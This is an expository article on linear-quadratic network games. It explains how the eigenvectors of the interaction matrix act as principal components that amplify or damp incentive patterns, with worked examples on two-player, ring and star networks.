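# How the Principal Components of an Interaction Matrix Determine Equilibrium Actions in Linear-Quadratic Network Games

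## The game, its equilibrium and its principal components

A network game is a model, used mostly in economics, of people or firms whose best choices depend on the choices of those they are linked to. For example, how long a pupil studies depends on how long friends study, and how much a firm produces depends on the output of its direct rivals. The network specifies who affects whom, and how strongly. In a linear-quadratic network game, choices vary continuously (hours, euros, tonnes) and each player's best choice is a linear function of the other players' choices. These games are unusually easy to solve because one matrix formula gives every player's choice at once.

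The formula is short but hard to interpret because it contains the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every player. That inverse adds up the influences that travel along every chain of links in the network. With fifty connected players, a change in one player's incentive generally changes the actions of the other forty-nine, some a lot, some hardly at all and, in certain games, some in the opposite direction. The eigenvectors of the network's matrix make these effects easier to understand. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the players, such as everyone up together or one half up and the other half down, that the game stretches or shrinks without changing its shape. Any list of private incentives is a mixture of these patterns, and the players' actions are the same mixture with each pattern rescaled. Economists who use this approach call the patterns principal components.

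*Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) introduced the standard form of the game to find the player whose removal would change total activity the most. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2020) introduced the analysis by principal components to determine whose incentives a planner with a limited budget should change.

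### Payoffs and best responses

There are n players, and player i chooses a number a_i, the action. Player i's payoff is

a_i (b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j) − a_i²/2 + terms that i cannot influence.

The bracket is what i earns per unit of action. Its first part, b_i, is the standalone incentive, which does not depend on anyone else and which Galeotti and colleagues call the standalone marginal return. Its second part comes from the other players' actions. The number g_ij, zero or positive, measures how strongly j's action affects i's incentive to act, and these numbers form the interaction matrix G. Nobody has a link to themselves, so g_ii = 0, and influence is equally strong in both directions, so G is symmetric (g_ij = g_ji). The interaction strength β scales all the network effects and can have either sign. The term a_i²/2 is the cost of acting, and each extra unit of action costs more than the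 one before.

To find i's best action, hold everyone else's action fixed and differentiate the payoff with respect to a_i. The result is b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j − a_i. The payoff curves downward in a_i, so it peaks at the one place where this derivative is zero:

a_i = b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j.

This is player i's best response. The terms that i cannot influence drop out when we differentiate, so they do not affect i's action, though they may greatly affect i's payoff.

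When β is positive, a higher action by one player raises the neighbours' incentive to act, so the actions are strategic complements. For example, when two students work on a joint assignment, the harder one works, the more the other's hours are worth. When β is negative, a higher action lowers the neighbours' incentive, so the actions are strategic substitutes. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the example of a book that is easy to lend, since someone whose friend has bought a copy has less reason to buy one. Both terms appear in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer), where the players are firms that compete in more than one market. Both terms describe only incentives, so an action can benefit the neighbours and still be a substitute for theirs, as when the friend's purchase leaves the borrower better off but less inclined to buy.

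Any payoff with the same best response as the quadratic one gives the same equilibrium. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses this fact to analyze peer effects, local public goods and competition between producers with one linear best-response rule. The model also allows costs that rise faster for some players than for others, once each player's payoff is divided by that player's own cost coefficient. However, this rescaling usually makes the interaction matrix asymmetric, and much of the analysis below relies on the symmetry of G.

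Signs and constant factors vary across the literature. Bramoullé and Kranton write δ for −β, so complements have a negative δ in their notation. The equilibrium formula in the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) is the standard one, but differentiating the interaction term in the book's payoff gives twice the network effect in that formula.

### Equilibrium, and how players might reach it

A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing their own action alone. In this game that means every player is at a best response at the same time, so all n equations must hold together. Stacking the actions into a vector a and the incentives into a vector b turns them into one line:

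a = b + βGa.

Moving βGa to the left gives (I − βG)a = b, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If I − βG has an inverse, the equilibrium is

a = (I − βG)⁻¹ b.

The smallest possible network has two players with one link between them, so g12 = g21 = 1. If b = (3, 2) and β = 0.5, the equations are a1 = 3 + 0.5·a2 and a2 = 2 + 0.5·a1, and the solution is a = (5.33, 4.67). Both players do much more than they would alone. With β = −0.5, the solution is a = (2.67, 0.67), and both do less than they would alone.

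Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, describes a simple process by which players could arrive at these numbers. In each round, everyone plays a best response to what the others did in the round before. If the players begin by ignoring each other, their first-round actions are b. The table tracks the two-player game from this starting point and adds a third case in which β is 1.2.

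| Round | β = 0.5 | β = −0.5 | β = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 3.5) | (2, 0.5) | (5.4, 5.6) |
| 3 | (4.75, 4) | (2.75, 1) | (9.72, 8.48) |
| 4 | (5, 4.38) | (2.5, 0.63) | (13.18, 13.66) |
| 5 | (5.19, 4.5) | (2.69, 0.75) | (19.40, 17.81) |
| Limit | (5.33, 4.67) | (2.67, 0.67) | none |

With β = 0.5, the actions rise to the equilibrium. With β = −0.5, they overshoot it, fall back and overshoot again by less each time, because each player responds to a cut by the other with an increase. With β = 1.2, the actions grow without bound because each player responds to an extra unit from the other with more than one unit.

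Written out, the second round is b + βGb, the third is b + βGb + β²G²b, and if the process settles, its limit is the whole series:

a = b + βGb + β²G²b + β³G³b + …

The first term is players' response to their own incentives, the second is their response to their neighbours' incentives, the third is their response to their neighbours' reactions, and so on. A walk is a route through the network that follows links from player to player and may revisit players. Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, explains that the entry of Gᵗ in row i and column j adds up all walks of length t from i to j, each counted as the product of its link weights. If every player has the same standalone incentive, say b_i = 1, then player i's equilibrium action is a weighted count of all the walks that start at i, with longer walks discounted by higher powers of β. Sociologists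 already used this number, called Katz–Bonacich centrality, to measure a person's standing in a network. People mostly cite Ballester and colleagues for linking it to equilibrium behaviour.

Under substitutes the powers of β alternate in sign, so walks of even length add to an action and walks of odd length subtract from it. In the two-player game, every walk from player 1 back to player 1 has even length, and these walks add up to 1 + β² + β⁴ + …, which is 4/3 whether β is 0.5 or −0.5. Every walk from player 1 to player 2 has odd length, and these add up to 2/3 when β is 0.5 and −2/3 when β is −0.5. Raising b1 by one unit therefore raises player 1's action by 4/3 in both cases, while player 2's action rises by 2/3 under complements and falls by 2/3 under substitutes. In larger networks two players may have both even and odd walks between them, so the net effect under substitutes can be positive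 or negative, as Bramoullé and Kranton note.

In the runaway column, where β = 1.2, the equation (I − βG)a = b still has a solution, a = (−12.27, −12.73). This solution is a Nash equilibrium if actions may be negative, and Bramoullé and Kranton point out that with unrestricted actions a unique solution exists for all but a few values of β. But it is an odd prediction for two players with positive incentives who encourage each other, and the rounds of best responses lead away from it. Before using the formula to describe behaviour, we therefore need to check whether the rounds settle, which we can do using eigenvalues.

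### Eigenvectors and the spectral theorem

A vector with n entries assigns one number to each player, so we can think of it as a pattern across the players. Multiplying a pattern v by G produces a new pattern in which player i's number is Σ_j g_ij v_j, the weighted sum of the neighbours' numbers in v. The new pattern is usually not a multiple of v. In the two-player network, for example, multiplying by G swaps the entries, so (3, 2) becomes (2, 3).

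Multiplying certain vectors by G only multiplies them by a number. In the two-player network, G maps (1, 1) to itself and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is −1 times the original. A non-zero vector u that satisfies Gu = λu for some number λ is an eigenvector of G, and λ is its eigenvalue, so this network has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Any non-zero multiple of an eigenvector satisfies the same equation, so eigenvectors are usually scaled to length 1. Here, that gives u1 = (1, 1)/√2 and u2 = (1, −1)/√2.

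The spectral theorem states that a symmetric n-by-n matrix of real numbers has n real eigenvalues, counting repeats, and n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is zero. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular because 1 − 1 = 0. Matrices that are not symmetric may have too few eigenvectors to be useful.

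Because G is symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal. Suppose u and v are eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ ≠ μ. Then (Gu) · v = λ(u · v) and u · (Gv) = μ(u · v). These two inner products are equal, since moving G from one side to the other only exchanges g_ij for g_ji, which are the same in a symmetric matrix. So λ(u · v) = μ(u · v), and since λ ≠ μ, u · v = 0. If influence runs one way only, g_ij and g_ji differ, so this argument fails and the eigenvectors need not be orthogonal.

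When an eigenvalue repeats, the theorem still supplies a perpendicular set of eigenvectors, but that set is no longer the only one. In a triangle of three players with equal links, for example, the eigenvalue −1 occurs twice, and any pattern whose entries add up to zero is an eigenvector for it. Galeotti and colleagues require distinct eigenvalues, a mild restriction because almost any small change to the link weights separates repeated ones.

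In matrix form the theorem reads

G = UΛUᵀ.

The columns of U are the eigenvectors u1, …, un. Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, from the largest, λ1, to the smallest, λn, and zeros elsewhere. Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. Because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, UᵀU = I.

The n eigenvectors are perpendicular, so every vector in n dimensions is a sum of multiples of them. The multiple of u_k in a vector b is the inner product u_k · b, called the projection of b onto that component. In the two-player game, b = (3, 2) has projections 5/√2 ≈ 3.54 onto u1 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 onto u2. These are the sum and difference of the incentives, each divided by √2.

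Repeated rounds of best responses reach the equilibrium from any starting point if and only if the spectral radius of βG, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The error in a round is the difference between the players' actions and the equilibrium. Subtracting a = b + βGa from the rule for the next round shows that the new error is βG times the old one. Each round therefore multiplies the error's component along each u_k by βλ_k. That component dies out if βλ_k lies between −1 and 1 and grows if it lies outside that range. Since the error can start with a component along any u_k, all the products βλ_k, which are the eigenvalues of βG, must lie between −1 and 1.

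When G has no negative entries, its eigenvalue of largest absolute value is λ1, and the condition becomes |β|λ1 < 1. For two players it is |β| < 1, which is why β = 1.2 failed. If every player has d links of weight 1, a vector with equal entries is an eigenvector with eigenvalue d, which is λ1. So if everyone has ten friends, |β| must be below 0.1 for the feedback to converge. In Ballester and colleagues' version of the condition, the rate at which a player's own costs rise must exceed the interaction strength times the network's largest eigenvalue. From here on, we assume the condition holds.

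### The equilibrium, one component at a time

Start from the equilibrium equation (I − βG)a = b and replace G by UΛUᵀ:

a − βUΛUᵀa = b.

Multiply both sides from the left by Uᵀ. As UᵀU is the identity, it drops out of the middle term, leaving

Uᵀa − βΛUᵀa = Uᵀb.

The k-th entry of Uᵀa is u_k · a, the projection of the actions onto component k, and the k-th entry of Uᵀb is the same thing for the incentives. Λ is diagonal, so it multiplies the k-th entry by λ_k and mixes nothing. The n tangled equations have become n separate ones,

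(1 − βλ_k)(u_k · a) = u_k · b,

and each needs only a division:

u_k · a = (u_k · b) / (1 − βλ_k).

The ratio 1/(1 − βλ_k) is the amplification factor of component k. It depends on the network only through λ_k and on the game through β. Galeotti and colleagues derive this result and build the rest of their paper on it.

Summing the rounds of best responses gives the same factor. If the incentive vector b equals u_k, then Gb is λ_k u_k, G²b is λ_k² u_k, and the series becomes u_k times 1 + βλ_k + (βλ_k)² + …, a geometric series with sum 1/(1 − βλ_k). This sum exceeds 1 when βλ_k is positive, because every round pushes actions in the same direction, and is below 1 when βλ_k is negative, because the rounds partly cancel.

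To return to individual players, add the components up again. Writing u_k(i) for player i's entry in u_k,

a_i = Σ_k u_k(i) (u_k · b) / (1 − βλ_k).

Player i's action is a sum of n terms, one for each eigenvector u_k. Each term is the product of u_k · b, which measures how much of the eigenvector is present in the incentives b, the factor by which the game amplifies it, and u_k(i), player i's entry in the eigenvector. Setting the length of u_k to 1 leaves its sign undetermined, but flipping the sign changes the signs of both u_k · b and u_k(i), so the action stays the same.

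Galeotti and colleagues identify three useful properties of the principal components. A change in incentives along one component changes actions along that same component, and the eigenvalue alone determines the size of the response. The components are also perpendicular, so a change along one leaves the others unchanged. By contrast, raising b1 alone changes a1, a2 and the actions of everyone else connected to player 1, directly or indirectly, by amounts that depend on the whole network. The first two properties hold for an eigenvector of any interaction matrix, but the third can fail when the matrix is asymmetric.

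The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero. If the network has any links, λ1 is therefore positive and λn is negative, so the game amplifies some pattern and damps another whether β is positive or negative. With βλ_k between −1 and 1, each factor lies between one half and infinity, so feedback can magnify a pattern without limit but can never cut it to less than half its size.

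Leng, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*, write the equilibrium in the same way and compare it to a signal-processing filter, which passes some frequencies and holds back others. The equilibrium gives more weight to patterns in which neighbours resemble each other when β > 0, and to patterns in which they differ when β < 0. Because of the floor of one half, the filter never shrinks a component by more than half.

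### The two players again

The two-player network has λ1 = 1 for the sum pattern (1, 1) and λ2 = −1 for the difference pattern (1, −1). Without the √2s, the incentives are

(3, 2) = 2.5·(1, 1) + 0.5·(1, −1),

an average of 2.5 and a deviation of half a unit to either side.

With β = 0.5, the factor on the sum is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the factor on the difference is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. The average doubles to 5, the deviation shrinks to 0.33, and the actions are (5.33, 4.67). With β = −0.5, the two factors swap, so the average falls to 1.67, the deviation doubles to 1, and the actions are (2.67, 0.67). These are the same actions that substitution gave earlier, and the two factors explain them. Complements raise total activity from 5 to 10 and narrow the gap between the players from 1 to 0.67. Substitutes reduce the total to 3.33 and widen the gap to 2, so player 2's action is a quarter of player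 1's, although player 2's incentive is two thirds of player 1's.

Jackson and Zenou treat the case in which both players have the same incentive. Each then acts 1/(1 − β) times as much as they would alone. This ratio, known in the literature as the social multiplier, is the amplification factor on the sum component. No other multiplier is needed in this case because the difference component is zero. When the players' incentives differ, a second multiplier applies to the difference component, and it falls as the first rises.

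Because the components are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem implies that their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the vector, so we can calculate each component's share. The squared length of b is 3² + 2² = 13, of which the sum component contributes 12.5, or 96 percent. Its share of the squared length of the action vector is 99.6 percent when β = 0.5 and about 74 percent when β = −0.5. In the latter case, the difference component's share rises from 4 percent in the incentives to about 26 percent in the actions.

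### What "principal component" means here

Principal components are best known from statistics, where an analyst uses many observations of several variables to compute their covariance matrix (the table of how the variables vary together) and then finds its eigenvectors. The eigenvalues are variances, so none is negative. The first component accounts for the most variation, and the second for the most of what remains. The analyst often discards the last few as noise.

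In the network game, G is given as part of the game rather than estimated from a sample, so its eigenvectors are exact. Because G has a zero diagonal, some of its eigenvalues are negative. They are ordered by signed value from λ1 down to λn, so the last component has the most negative eigenvalue, which may be large in magnitude. In the two-player network, the last eigenvalue is −1, as far from zero as the first, and discarding its component as noise would miss the main effect of the game with substitutes.

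Galeotti and colleagues justify the name "principal components" by a property that its two uses share. The pattern u whose products u_i u_j best approximate the entries g_ij, in squared error, is a multiple of u1. Subtracting those products and repeating the search on the remainder gives a multiple of u2, and so on. This works while the eigenvalues are positive. After that, products of the form u_i u_j no longer improve the approximation, and allowing a minus sign in front of them would rank the components by the absolute values of their eigenvalues instead. The quality of approximation therefore doesn't really explain the signed order. The amplification factor is a better reason for it, because it depends on the sign of λ as well as its size. For β > 0 the factor falls steadily from the first component to the last, and for β < 0 it rises steadily, so one ordering serves both kinds of game.

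For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue equals Σ_i Σ_j g_ij u(i) u(j). Each linked pair raises this sum if the two players' entries have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. High eigenvalues therefore belong to eigenvectors in which linked players mostly have entries of the same sign, and the lowest to those in which they mostly have opposite signs. The eigenvectors of G coincide with statistical principal components in one case. If players' incentives vary randomly and independently with equal variance, the covariance matrix of their actions over many observations has the same eigenvectors as G.

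## A ring of players: smooth and alternating patterns

The two-player game has only two patterns, one in which the players move together and one in which they move in opposite directions. Larger networks also have patterns in between. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate principal components with 14 players in a circle, each linked only to the player on either side, with weight 1. The components of this network are waves. The smoothest is flat, with the same value for every player, and the roughest changes sign from each player to the next.

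### The waves and their eigenvalues

Number the players 0 to 13. Multiplying a pattern v by G replaces each player's entry with the sum of the two neighbours' entries, v(i−1) + v(i+1). Take a wave that completes k cycles in one trip round the ring, v(i) = cos(2πki/14). The addition formula for cosines gives

cos(2πk(i−1)/14) + cos(2πk(i+1)/14) = 2cos(2πk/14) · cos(2πki/14).

The neighbours' sum is the same wave multiplied by 2cos(2πk/14), so the wave is an eigenvector of G with that factor as its eigenvalue. The same is true of sine waves. Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, derives the same sine and cosine waves from the ring's Laplacian, 2I − G. For a ring of n players, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), and subtracting them from 2 gives the eigenvalues of G.

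When k = 0 the wave is constant, and when k = 7 it alternates between +1 and −1. In both cases the sine version is zero everywhere, so the cosine is the only eigenvector. The six values of k in between give two eigenvectors each, for a total of 14. The table lists their eigenvalues and the amplification factors 1/(1 − βλ) for moderately strong complements and substitutes.

| Cycles round the ring (k) | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Factor, β = 0.4 | Factor, β = −0.4 |
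| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (constant) | 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 2 | 3.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 6 | −1.80 | 2 | 0.58 | 3.58 |
| 7 (alternating) | −2 | 1 | 0.56 | 5.00 |

Half the eigenvalue is the ratio of the average of a player's neighbours' entries to the player's own entry. In the wave with one cycle, this ratio is 90 percent, so the ring divides into a high side and a low side with a gradual change between them. With three cycles the ratio is 22 percent, and with four or more it is negative. High eigenvalues therefore correspond to smooth patterns and low eigenvalues to jagged ones. Galeotti and colleagues call the smooth patterns the global structure of the network and the jagged ones its local structure.

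### Why the order reverses

Suppose β = 0.4 and every player's incentive rises by one unit. At first, everyone does one unit more. Each player then sees two neighbours doing one unit more and adds 0.4 for each, or 0.8 in all. Everyone's extra 0.8 prompts another 0.64, and so on, so each player's action rises by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 units in total.

Now suppose that incentives rise by one unit for the even-numbered players and fall by one unit for the odd-numbered ones. The direct effect raises player 0's action by 1, but both neighbours do less, which under complements lowers it by 0.8. The neighbours' cuts are in turn reduced because their own neighbours do more, and this adds back 0.64. In total, player 0's action rises by 1 − 0.8 + 0.64 − … ≈ 0.56.

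Under substitutes, each of these reactions changes sign. When everyone's incentive rises, each player pulls back because their neighbours are doing more, so nearly half of the increase disappears. When incentives alternate, player 0's neighbours cut back, so player 0 does even more, which leads them to cut back further. This feedback multiplies the alternating pattern by 5, the same factor that applied to the constant pattern under complements.

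The two columns of factors are exact mirror images because every link on this ring joins an even-numbered player to an odd-numbered one. Reversing the sign of every odd-numbered player's incentive and action therefore reverses the sign of every neighbour's influence, which turns a game with interaction strength β into one with −β. The same argument applies to any bipartite network, meaning one whose players divide into two groups with all links running between the groups.

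### One player's incentive rises

Real changes in incentives rarely come as waves. Suppose only player 0's incentive rises, by one unit. This spike contains every wave, each with its peak at player 0. The game rescales the waves by their factors, and adding them up again gives the response of a player d steps away. With β = 0.4 it is

(1/14) · [5 + 2 · 3.58 · cos(2πd/14) + 2 · 2.00 · cos(4πd/14) + … + 0.56 · cos(πd)].

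At player 0, every cosine equals 1, and the response is 1.67. At player 7, on the opposite side of the ring, waves with an odd number of cycles are at their troughs and waves with an even number are at their peaks, so they cancel almost completely.

| Steps from player 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in action, β = 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
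| Change in action, β = −0.4 | 1.67 | −0.83 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The response roughly halves with each step away from player 0. Only player 0's incentive changes, so the other players' responses must satisfy a(d) = 0.4·[a(d−1) + a(d+1)]. If the response shrinks by a constant ratio r per step, this becomes r = 0.4(1 + r²), and the solution below 1 is r = 0.5. The decline slows near player 7 because influence arrives there from both directions. The response spreads further when interaction is stronger. The ratio is about 0.21 when β = 0.2 and about 0.82 when β = 0.49. The feedback on this ring stops converging when β reaches 0.5.

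For β = −0.4 the same equation gives r = −0.5. Player 0's neighbours do less, their other neighbours respond by doing more, and the change in activity keeps switching sign along the ring. So a player two steps away increases their activity by exactly as much under substitutes as under complements. Total activity, however, rises by 5 under complements and by only 0.56 under substitutes. These are the factors that multiply the constant pattern, which alone determines the total because the entries of every other wave add up to zero.

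### Rings that cannot alternate

Perfect alternation requires an even number of players. In a ring of five, if players 0, 2 and 4 go up and players 1 and 3 go down, neighbours 4 and 0 move in the same direction. The eigenvalues of this ring are 2, 0.62 (twice) and −1.62 (twice), so the lowest is above −2.

One eigenvector for −1.62 is (1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81). Players 2 and 3 are neighbours with the same sign, but their entries are the smallest, so this pair has the least effect on the sum Σ_i Σ_j g_ij u(i)u(j). Scaled to length 1, this eigenvector makes the sum as low as possible, at −1.62. The simpler alternating vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), also scaled to length 1, gives only −1.2.

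With β = −0.4, the largest amplification factor is 2.83 in the ring of five and 5 in the ring of 14. With β = 0.4 it is 5 in both, since a constant pattern fits a ring of any size. The odd ring therefore weakens the strongest feedback only under substitutes. If player 0's incentive rises by one unit under substitutes, player 0's action rises by 1.57 and each neighbour's falls by 0.71. The remaining two players both increase their actions by 0.20, even though they are neighbours of each other. Player 0's influence reaches each of them by a two-step route and a three-step route, whose contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel.

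The mismatch has less effect in longer odd rings because the pattern's swings can be smaller near it. The largest factor at β = −0.4 is 1.67 in a triangle, 2.83 in a ring of five and 4.60 in a ring of 15. In general, the lowest eigenvalue indicates how close a network is to being bipartite, which is why Galeotti and colleagues relate the last component to the problem of dividing players into two groups so that most links run between them.

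### When eigenvalues repeat

On the ring of 14, twelve of the eigenvectors come in pairs with the same eigenvalue. Any combination of a sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles is also an eigenvector, and it is the same wave shifted around the ring. The network doesn't determine where the wave peaks, so two programs may correctly return second principal components with peaks at different players, such as 0 and 5. The perfect ring violates the assumption of distinct eigenvalues, but Galeotti and colleagues note that slightly unequal link weights would select a particular orientation.

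The equilibrium does not depend on this choice. Both waves in a pair have the same amplification factor, so the game multiplies the whole part of b in the plane they span by that factor. Choosing a different pair of perpendicular waves in that plane changes the two projections of b but not their sum. For example, the one-cycle part of player 0's spike is a cosine that peaks at player 0. If we use waves centred on player 2 instead, we need both a cosine and a sine to describe it, but they add up to the same cosine.

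This also matters when eigenvalues are nearly equal. If the link between players 0 and 1 is very slightly stronger than the others, each pair separates into a wave that is symmetric about that link and a wave that crosses zero in the middle of it. If the link between players 3 and 4 is the stronger one instead, the waves line up with that link. Switching the stronger link changes the entries of the eigenvectors a lot but barely changes the equilibrium actions. When two eigenvalues are close, the combined size of the incentives' projections onto the pair is therefore much safer to interpret than one player's entry in either component.

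### Balancing a favourite action against the neighbours

Players on a ring may also simply want to match each other. Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021), in *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, study a coordination game in which each player has a favourite action f_i but loses something by differing from the neighbours. One of their examples is a software company whose designers have their own preferences about tools but work better when their tools are compatible with their colleagues'. Player i's payoff is

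−β Σ_j g_ij (a_i − a_j)² − (1 − β)(a_i − f_i)².

β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much matching matters relative to the favourite. Each player's link weights add up to 1, so every link on the ring has weight one half. The eigenvalues are cos(2πk/14), which range from 1 to −1.

Setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives

a_i = β Σ_j g_ij a_j + (1 − β) f_i.

This is the familiar best response with standalone incentive b_i = (1 − β)f_i. A component of the favourites with eigenvalue λ therefore appears in the actions multiplied by

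c = (1 − β)/(1 − βλ).

For the constant pattern, λ = 1 and c = 1. If everyone's favourite rises by one unit, everyone's action also rises by one unit, because players can match their neighbours without moving away from their own favourites. For every other pattern, c is below 1 and falls as λ falls. Coordination therefore damps every kind of disagreement, most strongly when it is between neighbours.

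With β = 0.8 and link weights of one half, the network effects are the same as with β = 0.4 and weights of 1, but each factor is one fifth of its value in the earlier table. The wave with one cycle keeps 72 percent of its size, and the alternating pattern keeps only 11 percent. The responses to a single spike also shrink to one fifth and add up to 1, so each player's action is a weighted average of everyone's favourites, with weight 0.33 on their own, 0.17 on each neighbour's and less on those further away.

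Suppose seven players in a row favour +1 and the other seven favour −1. In equilibrium, the player in the middle of the first group chooses 0.83, while a player at its edge, with one neighbour from each group, chooses 0.33. If the favoured actions alternate round the ring instead, everyone chooses 0.11 or −0.11. The players' actions are then close together, but each player is far from the action they favour.

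### Disagreement and welfare

To find out what such disagreement costs the players, suppose the favourites equal a single component u_k, so the actions are c·u_k. Summed over players, the loss from missing the favourites is (1 − β)(1 − c)². The loss from mismatched neighbours is 2β(1 − λ)c². Since β(1 − λ) equals (1 − β)(1 − c)/c, the two add up to

(1 − β)(1 − c²).

Because the components are perpendicular, the losses from different components add. The players' total loss is therefore (1 − β) times the squared length of the favourites minus the squared length of the actions, with the subtraction done first. The more the game damps a pattern of disagreement, the greater the loss from that pattern. *Discord and Harmony in Networks* gives the loss in a longer but equivalent form and uses it to study a planner who can choose or shift the favourites.

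Suppose the planner must choose favourites with an average of zero and a fixed squared length, so that only the arrangement of disagreement can vary, not the amount. A hostile planner, who wants to minimise total payoff, chooses the last component, u_n, which on the ring is the alternating pattern. A benevolent planner, who wants to maximise it, chooses u2, the wave with one cycle, in which two opposite sides disagree but neighbours nearly agree. (Without the zero average, the benevolent planner would give everyone the same favourite, at no loss to anyone.) With β = 0.8, the loss per unit of squared length is 0.198 for the alternating pattern, about twice the 0.097 for the wave.

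The paper also compares the covariance of players' actions in equilibrium. Across random pairs of players, it is highest when the favourites follow u_n and lowest when they follow u2. Across neighbours, the ranking is reversed. An adversary who damages welfare as much as possible therefore produces the least division in the population as a whole, so anyone judging the damage by overall polarisation would miss it.

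The result about local disagreement depends on measuring disagreement between neighbours by covariance. A footnote in the paper extends it to squared differences between actions, provided β is not too small, but for neighbours the condition should be that β is not too large. Alternating favourites produce the largest total squared difference between neighbours' actions when β is at most one third. When β = 0.8, the smooth wave's total is twice as large as theirs, because the alternating players' actions are so close together. About 80 percent of the alternating players' loss then comes from abandoning their favourites and 20 percent from failing to match their neighbours. The ranking of the patterns by welfare is unaffected, since it depends only on the factor c.

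In the main theorem, players already have favourites, and the planner can shift them at a cost equal to the sum of the squared changes. The lower a component's eigenvalue, the larger the planner's shift in that component relative to the amount already present. This holds for the hostile planner, who adds disagreement, and for the benevolent one, who removes it, as long as the budget is too small to remove all of it. With a small budget, the relative shifts are proportional to the losses per unit, and the paper shows that this remains true for a wide class of smooth cost functions. On the ring with β = 0.8, either planner would make about twice as large a percentage change to the alternating part as to the part with one cycle.

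Galeotti and colleagues apply this theorem to school friendship networks in which pupils mostly befriend others of their own race. In such networks λ2 is close to 1 and u2 follows the main social division. They conclude that an intervention strongly correlated with that division cannot be the best one for welfare. The argument is strong if coordination matters little. With β = 0.1, disagreement along a component with eigenvalue 0.9 lowers welfare about a fifteenth as much as disagreement along one with eigenvalue −1. With β = 0.8 it lowers welfare half as much, so the argument is weaker. The conclusion also fails if pupils' existing favourites differ almost entirely along the main division, because a benevolent planner then has little other disagreement to reduce and the best intervention follows that division.

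## A star: how unequal positions shape actions

On a ring, all players have the same position, so those with equal incentives choose equal actions. In a star, a central player is linked to every other player, and the outer players are linked only to the centre. With four outer players and link weights of 1, the centre has four neighbours and each outer player has one. This difference alone makes their actions unequal when everyone has the same standalone incentive, b_i = 1.

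### The components of the star

List the centre's entry first. Multiplying a pattern by G replaces the centre's entry with the sum of the outer entries, and each outer entry with the centre's. So (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 2, 2, 2, 2), which is twice the original, and (2, −1, −1, −1, −1) becomes (−4, 2, 2, 2, 2), which is −2 times the original. Both have length √8, so the eigenvectors for the eigenvalues 2 and −2 are

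u1 = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√8 and u5 = (2, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√8.

The other three eigenvalues are 0. Any pattern with a zero at the centre and outer entries that add up to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, because multiplying it by G gives zero everywhere. One perpendicular set is (0, 1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, (0, 1, 1, −2, 0)/√6 and (0, 1, 1, 1, −3)/√12.

Equal incentives have a projection of 6/√8 onto u1, −2/√8 onto u5 and zero onto the other three. Without the square roots,

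(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) = 0.75·(2, 1, 1, 1, 1) − 0.25·(2, −1, −1, −1, −1).

The game multiplies the first part by 1/(1 − 2β) and the second by 1/(1 + 2β). Each action in the table is the sum of the contributions from u1 and u5, in that order.

| β | Factor on u1 | Factor on u5 | Centre's action | Each outer player's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2/3 | 3 − 0.33 = 2.67 | 1.5 + 0.17 = 1.67 |
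| −0.25 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

Each of these actions is a best response to the others. With β = 0.25, the centre's best response is 1 + 0.25·(4 × 1.67) = 2.67 and each outer player's is 1 + 0.25·2.67 = 1.67. With β = −0.25, the centre's best response is 1 − 0.25·4 = 0. The centre is each outer player's only neighbour, so the outer players choose 1, as they would alone.

The best-connected player is therefore the most active under complements and the least active under substitutes. If β falls below −0.25, the formula gives the centre a negative action, which is impossible if actions are hours or tonnes. The next section deals with actions that cannot fall below zero. In larger stars, the centre's action turns negative at values of β closer to zero. With m outer players, it is (1 + mβ)/(1 − mβ²), which reaches zero at β = −1/m. For m = 100 that is −0.01, whereas the rounds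 of best responses keep settling until β reaches −0.1.

### Which components the incentives contain

An eigenvalue affects the equilibrium only if the incentive vector b has a component along its eigenvector. Suppose the centre's incentive is 2 and each outer player's is 1, so that b is a multiple of u1. With β = −0.25 the largest amplification factor is still 2, but it applies to u5, which is orthogonal to b. The actions are therefore two thirds of the incentives, or 1.33 for the centre and 0.67 for each outer player. The centre's action is now twice each outer player's, whereas before it was zero with the same network and interaction strength.

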